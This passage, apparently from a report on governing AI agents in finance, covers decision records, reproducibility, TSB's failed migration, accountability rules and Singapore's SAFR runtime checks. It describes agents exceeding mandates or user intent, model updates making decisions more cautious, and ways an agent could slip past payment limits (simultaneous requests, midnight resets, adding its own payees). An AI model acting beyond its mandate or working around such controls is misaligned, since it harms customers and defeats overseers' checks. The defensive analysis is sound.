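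Without practice, experienced accountants forgot how to do the work, and two who had joined the department around the time the software arrived never learned the finer points. This made the work harder to do by hand, which gave everyone more reason to rely on the software.

The firm's managers made the problem worse. They had appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the others, but they only encouraged the rest of the team to attend and never tested anyone's skills. Stricter rules seemed unnecessary because the software was saving time and causing no visible trouble. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward. By then, the other accountants had lost most of their expertise.

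To relearn the work, the accountants opened old client files in the retired software, extracted Excel forms and tried to work out the software's rules from them. They also studied the software's manual and the tax law. AccComp made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to change systems.

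The missing entries are the strongest evidence in the study, because people outside the firm noticed the resulting errors. The explanation of how the skills disappeared depends on what staff remembered years later about their own attention. Only four interviewees had lost skills themselves, and nobody had measured those skills before or after. The researchers learned of the problem because something had gone wrong, so the study cannot show how often or how quickly automation has this effect. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), appears to describe the same firm, so it does not add a second case.

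The same could plausibly happen with AI agents, since staff lose practice when an agent handles credit files for years. An agent that made frequent, obvious mistakes might keep its users more alert than AccComp's software did. But relearning the work could be harder, because AccComp's accountants could study software that followed fixed rules, while an agent built on a language model may have no such rules for staff to copy into a spreadsheet.

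### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

A firm can lose knowledge much faster by dismissing the people who have it. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, told a union that it would cut 90 jobs. An AI voice bot was to replace 45 of those jobs on the customer phone line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Managers, not an AI agent, decided to make the cuts.

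The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. That is about nine calls a day for each of 45 people working a five-day week. Unless the calls were very long, even the bank's figure seems too small to justify cutting 45 full-time jobs.

The union's members reported that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. The bank's public explanation was vaguer. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job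 cuts, admits error*, a spokesperson said the bank had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and had apologised to the employees.

The bank offered the 45 people a choice of keeping their jobs, moving to another role or leaving with a payment. It could still offer them their old jobs because it changed its mind within weeks. A decision to replace staff with an automated system becomes harder to reverse once the staff have found other work.

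Suppose 30 of the 45 had already left, each had answered 40 calls a day, and replacements took 80 working days to hire and train. The bank would have had to cover 96,000 calls in the meantime. The new staff would also have lacked their predecessors' experience, which in some cases went back decades. A bank can reduce this risk by first moving people to other work, so that it can recall them until the new system has handled a busy period.

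The bank has continued to automate. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without staff. It also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that a contractor in Johannesburg had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. Those cuts may prove better justified than the 45 in Australia, but the bank would find them harder to reverse because it did not employ the workers. If staff handle only one conversation in ten and the chatbot fails, they would have about ten times as many to handle.

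### What a decision record must contain

AccComp's accountants could relearn their work partly because the old client files still existed. An institution that uses an agent needs similar evidence for each important decision. The table shows a decision record for an agent that refuses a loan.

| Part of the record | What the bank keeps | What it can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Which system made the decision |
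| Instructions | The agent's instructions, the credit policy and cutoffs then in force, and how any group of agents divided the work | Which rules applied |
| Retrieved data | Copies of the documents and figures the agent received | What information it had |
| Stored memory | Any notes from earlier cases that it used | Whether an old error affected the new decision |
| Tool calls | Each request to another system and the full response, with times | What the agent did, and whether another system failed |
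| Authority | The agent's mandate, its approval triggers and who set them | Whether the agent was allowed to refuse the loan |
| Human interventions | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took and what they changed | Whether a person really checked the decision |

The bank has to keep copies of the data because a link to a credit report may later open a different version. It also has to record how the agents were arranged. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 invented financial cases to one agent and then to a chain of ten, all built on the same small language model. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time it was run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the cases.

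The record should also include the agent's written reasons, though the bank should not assume that they explain the result. The audit log in SAFR, a Singaporean framework for checking an agent's actions before they run, is one place to store this evidence.

### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from likely options. A setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is, and at zero the model picks the most likely option each time. Reusing the same *seed*, the number that starts a sequence of random choices, can help to repeat those choices.

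Han tested these controls on the 32 cases. With the temperature at zero, a small model that Han ran locally always gave the same answer to the same case, across 320 runs. With neither setting fixed, a single agent gave its most common answer to a case 83% of the time on average, and a chain of ten agents did so 74% of the time.

A bank has less control over a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Han ran one such model at zero temperature, fixed to a dated version, and one answer in 320 still differed. Claude Opus 5, a newer model from the AI company Anthropic, rejected requests that set the temperature. In one of its 960 runs, it referred a loan application to a person instead of approving it as usual. Han presents these results as proof that a model is not guaranteed to repeat its answers, but there are too few to show how often the answers differ.

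Suppliers also replace their models. Han tested four versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days, and the first two gave the same answers. In the third and fourth versions, about three decisions in 32 differed from the original answers, and the new decisions were always more cautious, such as holding shares rather than buying them. These two versions changed different cases, so a bank could not predict from one update which decisions the next would affect.

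Once the supplier retires a model, the bank can no longer run it. The bank can run the file of a refused loan through the new model, but an approval does not prove that the original refusal was wrong, and a second refusal may have a different reason.

If many banks depend on the same few suppliers of AI models, retiring one model could affect their ability to reconstruct old decisions. Han found similar concentration in mortgage lending, where two underwriting systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of automated decisions each year from 2019 to 2023 in six large US states. The data do not show that lenders lost the ability to reconstruct those decisions.

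A bank can avoid losing access to a retired model by running one whose files it holds itself or by negotiating to keep the old version available. Otherwise, it could use the months before the model's retirement to rerun the decisions that customers are most likely to dispute, changing one fact at a time and saving the answers. This would preserve some evidence of what influenced each decision.

### Testing the idea of a verifiability gap

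Han's name for the missing evidence is the *verifiability gap*:

gap = verification required − verification available

The gap is zero if the available verification meets or exceeds the requirement. The requirement rises with the agent's authority, so an agent that can refuse a loan needs better evidence than one that only summarises the application. The available verification depends on whether the bank can faithfully explain the decision and whether it can reproduce it.

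Han's clearest example uses a conventional credit formula, not an AI agent. Han built one version from real credit records and a second from a larger set, keeping the same rules. The two were almost equally accurate overall but decided differently on 23 of 1,937 other applicants. The first version gave applicant 2270 a risk score of 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cutoff for refusal. The second gave 0.5488, which meant referring the application to a person.

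A lender that had kept only the second version could not have reproduced the refusal. Han used the first version to reproduce it exactly and test the stated reasons for it. Changing each of three facts in turn brought the score below the cutoff, as expected from those reasons.

A lender that cannot reproduce a decision like this one has failed to save a formula with a few variables, which takes up almost no storage space. Han's argument is stronger for hosted AI models, which a bank often cannot copy, though the direct evidence for those models is a few changed answers to invented cases.

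A bank may not need to be able to reproduce every decision. Lenders cannot rerun a human loan officer's judgement from 18 months ago, and have long defended such decisions with the file, the policy and the officer's notes. If the record shows that an applicant's verified income was below a written minimum, running the agent again adds little to that evidence.

Rerunning a decision matters more when it depended on the agent's judgement, because rerunning lets the bank test the agent's stated reasons. An officer's explanation may also be unreliable, but an agent may apply the same hidden mistake to thousands of applicants.

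Reproducing a decision does not show that it was a good one. In another of Han's tests, a small language model at zero temperature gave identical answers and identical written records every time it assessed 32 real applications, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the earlier credit formula had refused.

The formula for the gap also looks more precise than it is, because nobody has a way to measure how much verification a loan refusal requires. Han offers a version measured in bits of stored information, but concedes that a bank could satisfy it by storing a lot of irrelevant data. The experiments measure reproducibility but not the quality of explanations.

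Han advises institutions to give an agent only as much authority as the evidence can support, and to reapprove that authority when the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence materially changes. This advice does not depend on the formula, and it seems right for decisions that a customer or regulator may question years later. For minor reversible tasks, keeping all the evidence may not be worthwhile.

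### Reconstructing a refused loan after 18 months

Suppose a bank's AI agent refuses a baker a loan. The monthly repayment would have been $1,050, and the bank's policy limits repayments to 15% of a business's monthly income. Eighteen months later she complains that her income was high enough. By then the supplier has retired the model the agent used, and the bank has raised its limit to 18%.

The bank without a proper record has her application and a letter that mentions "insufficient income". It runs her application through its current agent, which approves the loan. The approval may reflect the new limit, the new model or 18 months of additional bank statements. The bank cannot tell whether it was wrong to refuse her, so it probably defends the refusal or pays her to end the dispute.

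The bank with a full record can start from the agent's tool calls. The agent requested three months of statements, but the system returned only two, each showing income of $9,000. The agent divided the total by three, which gave an average of $6,000. The repayment was 17.5% of that average, above the limit, but only 11.7% of her real income.

The bank has found the error without running the retired model. It can also search its other records for requests that returned too few statements. From the record of human interventions, the bank might learn that an officer approved the refusal after 20 seconds, having seen only the average. If so, it should change what its officers see.

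The bank cannot tell from the record whether the agent would have approved the loan with the correct income, since the agent might have found another reason to refuse. If the bank still has the old model, it can add the missing statement and run the case several times. Otherwise, someone has to assess the application by hand under the policy in force at the time, so the bank still needs a person who can do the agent's work.

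### Drills, rotation, specialists and retained records

Keeping the old system is the remedy with the most direct evidence, because Han recovered a past decision exactly by running the original credit formula. However, that formula was simple, and its old and new versions rarely disagreed. For a hosted agent, the bank may be able to keep only a record of what the agent received and did. The bank should keep this record for at least as long as customers and regulators can challenge the decision, and must protect the personal data in it.

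AccComp's experience suggests that compulsory training, practice cases and written manuals can restore a lost skill. The firm used all three at once, alongside self-study and the pressure of real work, so nobody can tell which helped most. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave it to later research to test ways of preventing the loss.

AccComp, the firm in their study, had retained one specialist, who left when the firm most needed help. A bank should therefore have at least two people who can do the work unaided, and give them enough real cases to stay in practice. These specialists can also explain old systems that others have forgotten, such as the code that caused Knight Capital's losses nine years after the firm had stopped using it.

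Rotation would spread this knowledge by having each team member regularly do manual work. New employees could start with manual work so that they fully learn the task, unlike the two accountants who never did. Work would be slower, since people who often change tasks have less time to become expert in any one of them. AccComp did not try rotation, so the study supports the reasoning behind it but does not show that it works.

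AccComp did not hold manual drills before it withdrew the software either. A drill would probably have exposed the missing depreciation entries if staff had prepared a complete tax report from the original purchase records. Checking a single calculation would not have revealed a step they did not know about. A bank could run a similar drill by having staff decide closed credit files without seeing the agent's answers, then comparing the results. Where they differ, the bank should check the original evidence, because the agent may have been wrong.

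A drill should also measure how much work people can handle. Suppose an agent reviews 2,000 money-laundering alerts a day, and the bank has kept ten analysts who can each review 25. During a five-day outage, they would complete 1,250 alerts and leave 8,750 waiting. They could still review the 200 most serious alerts each day, but only if the bank can identify them without the agent.

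## Who answers for an agent: TSB and the rules since

Good records let a bank find out what its agent did, but somebody still has to answer for it. In the UK, regulators can penalise a senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. They did so after TSB, a retail bank, botched its move to a new computer system in April 2018, although that move involved no AI agent.

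### A switch that TSB could not undo

Lloyds Banking Group split off TSB in 2014, but TSB and its 5.2 million customers still depended on Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and planned to move it to a UK version of Sabadell's own banking software. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* reports that TSB expected the change to cut its costs by £160 million a year.

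TSB moved a few services early, including its cash machines and mobile app, and nearly everything else over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to review the failure, described a single switch of this kind as the fastest, cheapest and least complex method. But the firm found that TSB had not thought enough about the risks and that executives had not shown the board a full range of alternatives.

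IBM, which TSB brought in to help with repairs, said it had run and reversed several trial migrations on a similar project. It then opened the new system to project members, staff and selected groups of customers before everyone else. A fault that appeared at the staff stage would have inconvenienced employees rather than millions of customers.

TSB's board rejects part of this criticism. In its response to the review, TSB (2019) cites the services it moved early, nine successful rehearsals and transition events, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The FCA found that the early services were technically simpler than the later ones, so their success was weak evidence that the rest would work.

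Until 10 April, TSB could have left its contract with Lloyds another way, by having Lloyds' system copied and paying another company to run the copy. That day the board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that gave up this option, although testing of the new system did not finish until 17 April. Once the customer data had moved, TSB would have only a very short time before Lloyds disabled the old system. The PRA concluded that going back was then "essentially impossible".

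TSB had also tested only one of the new system's two data centres, which were meant to run together so that one could carry on if the other failed. SABIS had proposed this, and according to the PRA, TSB's IT staff agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not refer it to a senior committee, because they saw it as purely technical. The two centres turned out to have inconsistent settings, which testing both would probably have revealed.

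A bank could make the same mistake with an agent. An engineer who raises an agent's payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000 may see this as a change to a settings file, but the bank can now lose ten times as much on a single payment.

### What happened to the customers

The customer data arrived intact, but many customers could not get to their money. When the website and app failed, they overloaded the call centres, then queued in branches where the systems were slow. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks. Some customers could see other people's accounts, and at the peak fraudsters attacked TSB's customers 70 times as often as usual, according to Computer Weekly.

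TSB had prepared for a much smaller problem. Its instructions for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours, and in rehearsals it assumed that staff would fix everything within a few days. The bank did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, or about £145 per complaint.

In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The Bank of England puts the combined fines at £69.5 million before a 30% discount for settling.

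### The manager who relied on a letter

Carlos Abarca became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, and at TSB he was responsible for managing the bank's relationship with SABIS.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On 5 April 2018 it told Abarca in writing that it was confident the system would be ready. Three of the critical subcontractors had confirmed they were prepared, and SABIS expected the same from the fourth, which replied five days later. However, some tests were unfinished, and nearly all the confirmations came with caveats about outstanding work.

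On 17 April Abarca gave the board a written assurance that SABIS was prepared. He devoted one paragraph to the subject and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. The PRA found that the letter partly expressed good intentions and expectations, and that Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' claims. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the early services, even though he had helped produce a report on those problems in October 2017.

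In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £116,600, or 15% of his annual income, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled. He had accepted a supplier's assurance when he had reasons to question it. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest, or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

### What "reasonable steps" could mean for an agent

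The Senior Managers regime has applied to UK banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it must show that they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

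The PRA fined Abarca under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. The PRA accepts that managers delegate work, but says people in these roles "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

Suppose a head of payments is responsible for an agent that makes 40,000 decisions a day. Checking them all, at two minutes each, would take about 180 people, so she has staff check a random sample of 200 a day instead. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the first day's sample has only an 18% chance of including an error. After five days the chance is 63%, but by then the agent has made about 200 wrong decisions.

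Whether her sample is reasonable depends on what those decisions do. If 200 payments carry the wrong reference number, that is a nuisance, but if they go to the wrong accounts, the bank might never recover the money. To guard against wrong accounts, she would need limits that work before the money leaves, because no practical amount of checking afterward would be fast enough.

A regulator would therefore probably look hardest at what she did before the agent made its mistake. The TSB case suggests some questions it might ask. If a supplier told her that a new model was ready, did she ask which tests it had passed and which remained? If the agent exceeded its mandate twice in its first month, did she find out why before giving it more authority? She also needs to have told her engineers which changes require her approval, or she may never hear about the most dangerous ones.

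The comparison with TSB has limits. Abarca faced one large, visible decision and had 12 days between receiving the letter and giving his assurance. A manager in charge of an agent may approve it once and then be responsible for thousands of small decisions she never sees. No published case shows how a regulator would judge her.

### Pressure on UK regulators to be more specific

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the UK's financial regulators, criticised this uncertainty in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance senior managers need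 before they can defend their use of it.

The FCA has maintained that it does not need special rules for AI. Because technology changes faster than detailed rules can, it relies on the Senior Managers regime and on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A week after the committee's report, the FCA opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance under Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, who was due to report to its board that summer.

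The committee's criticism is fair even if the FCA is right about rules. A head of payments who wants to obey the law can't tell from the words "reasonable steps" whether checking 200 decisions a day is enough. A cautious manager might refuse to use a helpful agent, while a less cautious one might deploy it and hope a regulator later agrees that her checks were enough.

### The gap in US guidance

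On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on managing *model risk*, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with two other agencies and intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks should still use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

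The guidance can therefore apply to only part of a decision. Suppose a lender's agent requests a credit score from a statistical model, reads the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. The guidance applies to the model that produced the score but not to the agent that decided how much weight to give it.

The gap matters less in practice than it seems, because SR 26-2 is not binding even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance also recommends that banks identify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. This is close to the British idea of a named manager, but a US bank that ignores the recommendation breaks no rule.

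The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, announced that it and the other two agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects comments from banks and the public, and any new guidance would come later.

FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, has addressed agents more specifically in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended. Their reasoning may take so many steps that a firm cannot trace how they reached a result. They may also mishandle sensitive data, lack knowledge of the industry, or harm investors by pursuing a badly designed goal.

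FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA's report creates no new legal requirements, and brokers must still supervise their business. A broker could use the list to check its plans, but FINRA does not specify how much monitoring would satisfy the duty to supervise.

### When everyone has a partial excuse

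Responsibility for an agent is often spread across several people and firms. Suppose a supplier updates the model underlying a bank's agent, and the agent then wrongly cuts the credit lines of 900 customers. Each party contributed to the error but has a defence.

| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence | The weakness in that defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | The agent's purpose and mandate | The developers' tests looked good | She could have capped the number of cuts per day |
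| Developer | The agent's instructions and tools | The agent worked until the model changed | The team could have tested the new version first |
| Supplier | The model | It did not know how the bank used the model | It may have known that the new version behaved differently |
| Reviewer | Approval of a sample of cases | Every case he saw looked reasonable | He could have asked why there were suddenly so many |

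TSB had a similar chain. Subcontractors reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca and Abarca reassured the board.

The Senior Managers regime deals with this by making one person responsible for the whole area, whatever others did wrong. This gives that person a reason to check what others tell her, but it can also make her a convenient person to blame for a system she had little power to change, which is Ben Green's objection to human oversight of algorithms. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection. If the head of lending had asked for a cap on daily cuts and the board had refused, a written record of the request would help her.

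Engineers at Santander's AI laboratory propose assigning these roles before anything goes wrong (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*). They cite a proof that checking whether a chain of decisions could leave nobody responsible is, in general, computationally intractable. Instead, they would list every agent with its owner, permissions and links to other agents, and assign each kind of collective outcome to a named human role. Their scheme is less precise about who is accountable for monitoring how a group of agents behaves, naming the "chief risk officer or risk committee". If a bank chose the committee, responsibility would again be spread among its members.

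### How agents can pass every check and still discriminate

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm that no individual agent's checks reveal. Their example involves lending to people with short credit histories, whose ability to repay is harder to estimate. Each agent reduces an applicant's score to allow for this uncertainty:

final score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

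Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay and both have an estimate of 0.60. The uncertainty is 0.30 for the one with a long credit history and 0.65 for the other. With a caution of 0.3, their final scores are 0.51 and 0.405. If the cutoff is 0.45, the agent accepts the applicant with the long credit history and refuses the other.

The agent still passes its fairness check, which requires only that applicants with the same final score receive the same decision. But if people from one ethnic group tend to have shorter credit histories, it will refuse more of them even when they are as likely to repay as other applicants.

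The researchers simulated 200 such agents, which adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no agent failed its check. In a second version, software monitored the overall gap and, whenever it exceeded 5 points, restricted some agents and corrected the others' behaviour. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

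The simulation proves less than the paper's title suggests. The agents were simple formulas, not language models, and the researchers programmed their caution to rise on average at every step, so the growing gap was built in. The corrective software also had access to the exact gap, which a real bank would have to estimate. The simulation did not measure what the corrections would cost. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and claim only to illustrate a mechanism.

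A more basic problem is that the example does not need multiple agents, because the fault lies in a weak fairness check. One agent using the formula would discriminate in the same way, and a bank could discover this by comparing that agent's approval rates for the two groups.

The general argument still holds, because a chain of agents can also fail a stronger check. Suppose an application must pass four agents, which examine identity, fraud, income and affordability. Each passes 95% of applicants from one group and 91% from another. The bank allows a gap of 5 points, so every agent complies. If their decisions are independent, about 81% of the first group pass all four, but only 69% of the second. The overall gap is about 13 points, and a manager who looks only at her own agent will not see it.

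The researchers also tested a monitor meant to detect trouble earlier. It compares the current mix of an agent group's decisions with the expected mix and raises an alarm when the two diverge. In a simulation, its median warning came 65 steps before prohibited actions became common enough to count as a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But in that simulation, harmless decisions shifted first by design. If an agent went straight to a prohibited action, the new monitor would have no early change to detect.

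The legal consequences of an approval gap depend on the country and may change. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues assume that US fair-lending law covers discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory intent. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that effects test from its main fair-lending regulation.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

The TSB case supports the view that existing rules are enough. The PRA applied general duties to manage suppliers and take reasonable steps, and did not need a special rule about moving a bank's data in one weekend. Those duties would apply equally to a bank that deployed an agent without testing it. A detailed rule written for today's agents might soon be out of date, and a bank could follow it exactly while ignoring a danger that regulators had not foreseen.

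But the penalty on Abarca came five years after customers lost access to their accounts. General duties work well for assigning blame after a visible disaster, but they give managers much less guidance beforehand. They may also work poorly when the harm is hard to see. TSB's customers knew at once that they could not log in, but an applicant refused by a chain of four agents has no way to know that people like her are refused more often.

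AI agents do not seem to require a new principle of responsibility. A bank should answer for what its agents do, and a senior manager should answer for taking reasonable steps to control them. But managers lack an account of which steps are reasonable. The PRA already publishes hypothetical examples of how a manager might be accountable, including one about failing to monitor a supplier. It could add one in which an agent makes thousands of decisions an hour, and specify the testing, limits and monitoring it would expect.

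The case for a binding rule is stronger where several agents contribute to one outcome. With the four agents, a regulator could require the bank to measure approval rates at the end of the chain and name one person responsible for the result, even if each agent had a different manager and passed its own test.

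## Checking each action before it runs: Singapore's SAFR framework

Software can test every decision an AI agent makes against the bank's rules before any money moves, even at 40,000 decisions a day, which is too many for a head of payments to read. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on how to build such a check. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, rather than during testing beforehand. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop SAFR: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

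### An industry proposal, not a rule

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so each institution has to build or buy its own version. Banks in Singapore are not required to adopt SAFR, and adopting it does not entitle them to claim that MAS has approved their agents.

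MAS is setting out its expectations separately, in its Guidelines on AI Risk Management. *Fintech 2026* (Ang and Samynathan, 2026) reports that MAS consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026, and that the draft covers AI agents. In August, MAS told parliament it was still finalising the guidelines and would base them on principles rather than fixed technical rules, according to PYMNTS. Banks may therefore still have to work out for themselves how to check an agent's actions, and SAFR describes one way to do this in detail.

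According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, the white paper identifies three gaps in existing controls. First, banks review models before launch and audit them afterward, but nobody checks an action as it happens. Second, when a system needs a person, it typically sends "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. (Knight Capital's unread emails about its faulty router show how easily staff can miss a notification.) Third, each institution builds its own safeguards, which do not work with other institutions'. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that monitors the traffic SAFR would check, so his view that banks need such software deserves some caution.

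### From proposal to log

Suppose a company's agent is about to pay a supplier $45,000. Under SAFR, the agent submits a *governance envelope* before sending the payment. This is a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. It includes the type of action, details such as the amount and the payee, and a trace of the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

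Four components then process the envelope, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The first, *agent identity*, matches the proposed action to an agent in the institution's registry before any other test begins. This works only if the institution can tell its agents apart. If two agents and a developer share a password, the institution cannot tell which of them proposed the payment. The software must also confirm that this agent has authority to make payments.

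The *controls repository* contains the institution's rules, which come from its own policies, regulation, product terms and users' mandates. A spending limit that a customer signed under AP2, the payment protocol, could become one of these rules. Some rules can be checked with certainty, such as whether $45,000 is below a $50,000 limit. Others concern the AI itself, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough. Boksic notes that checking these often gives only a probability, so someone at the institution has to decide how much doubt to accept.

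The *disposition engine* tests the action against the rules that apply and chooses one of four outcomes. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Outcome | What happens to the action | Example for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It runs immediately | A regular supplier's usual monthly invoice |
| Observe | It runs, but the system flags it for monitoring | A regular supplier's invoice at twice the usual amount |
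| Escalate | It waits for a person to decide | The first payment to a new account |
| Deny | It does not run | A payment above the agent's limit |

The choice depends on whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A $45,000 batch transfer, which the company could recall for some errors, might therefore run automatically, while a stablecoin transfer of the same amount might need a person's approval. "Observe" flags an unusual payment but does not delay it, so a person who looks at an instant payment the next morning can only ask for the money back.

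The last component, the *audit log*, records every decision so that any alteration can be detected. It includes the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took. These records could supply much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect an agent to these components. With *native integration*, the agent produces its own governance record before each action. With a *gateway*, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway suits agents that the institution did not build, but it may have less information about the reasons for an agent's actions.

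### What the trials have shown

The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its private bank, Bank of Singapore. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises MAS's account of these examples. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments that support compliance checks. Other agents draft material for clients within approved limits on content.

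The payments trials are the most relevant to reversal, since an assessment or a draft has no outside effect until somebody uses it. MAS says the payments agents improved efficiency and the wealth-management agents made compliance review faster and more consistent, but the summary gives no figures for either. To judge the checkpoint, an institution would want to know how many wrong actions it stopped, how many correct ones it delayed, and for how long. The next round of trials could provide those figures. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that the Future of Finance Institute will support industry pilots and tests in a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments.

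Companies outside Singapore are building similar products. PYMNTS reports that in May 2026 Fiserv, an American supplier of banking technology, launched a system for running and controlling banks' agents, with kill switches, human approval and audit trails. Six banks helped build it, and two institutions were running a test version by August.

### Six payments of $45,000

The value of checking actions in advance depends heavily on the rules. In a hypothetical case, a company lets its agent pay up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a day. One morning the agent proposes six payments of $45,000, or $270,000 in total. Each is below the single-payment limit, so that limit alone would let all six through. The daily limit allows the first four, which total $180,000. The fifth would bring the total to $225,000, so the engine pauses it for a person to decide. It pauses the sixth for the same reason,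 though a payment of $20,000 or less could still go through.

The daily limit works only if the total is up to date. Suppose the agent proposes all six payments within a second, and the engine adds a payment to the total only after the bank has sent it. The total is still zero at each check, so all six payments pass. *From Tasks to Teams*, which presents a framework for testing groups of agents in finance, lists stale information and timing conflicts between agents among the hazards that ordinary performance scores don't capture. The engine can avoid this by reserving $45,000 of the limit as soon as it approves each payment, and releasing that amount if the payment fails.

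The company also has to decide which agents and what period the limit covers. If it runs three copies of the agent and gives each a daily limit of $200,000, together they can pay out $600,000 a day. A single limit on the company's account would prevent this. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent could send four payments at 11:55 p.m. and four more at 12:05 a.m., for a total of $360,000 in ten minutes. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would stop the agent after the first four payments, at $180,000.

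Even then, $180,000 could go to a fraudster before anyone looks. Suppose all six payments go to an account the company has never paid, and another rule requires a person to approve the first payment to any new account. The engine pauses the first payment, and no money leaves until someone has looked at it. If the payments were to six regular suppliers, this rule would have no effect, and the company would depend on the daily limit.

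The rule on new payees should apply to the account number as well as the supplier's name, because a fraudster may pose as a regular supplier and ask the company to update its bank details. It should also continue to apply for a while after the first approval. Otherwise, once a person approves one payment of $45,000, the agent can send three more to the same account before it reaches the daily limit. The company could cap total payments to a new account at $50,000 for the first week, so that the second payment also needs approval.

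None of this helps if the agent can add accounts to the approved list by itself. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* warns that an agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines powers that companies have long kept apart. It reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account. If the agent changes any of these after a person approves the payment, the approval no longer counts.

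### Rules nobody wrote

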